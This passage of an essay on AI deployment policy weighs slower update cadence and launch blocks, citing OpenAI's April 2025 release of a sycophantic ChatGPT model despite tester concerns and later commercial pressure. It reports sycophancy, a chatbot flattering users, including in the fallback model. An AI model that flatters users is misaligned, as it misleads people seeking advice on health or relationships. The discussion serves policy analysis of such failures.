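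The case for slowing down updates is strongest where harm appears late and users cannot easily see it. Frequent updates seem reasonable for Tab, where a bad suggestion distracts the user only for a moment. For a chatbot that gives advice about health or relationships, changing its personality every few hours has little benefit and could do a lot of harm.

Launch blocks address the failure in April 2025 most directly, because some of OpenAI's testers had noticed a problem and the company released the model anyway. A rule that lets qualitative concerns stop a launch would have given those testers more influence. Someone would still have to decide that a vague concern outweighed a favourable A/B test. To work at Cursor's pace, the rule would need people to review only occasional versions and automated tests to handle the rest. A block also needs a safe version to fall back on, and OpenAI's fallback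 was already sycophantic.

Commercial pressure makes it harder to block a launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, six months after the rollback, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The power to block a launch should therefore belong to people whose targets do not depend on how many users come back.
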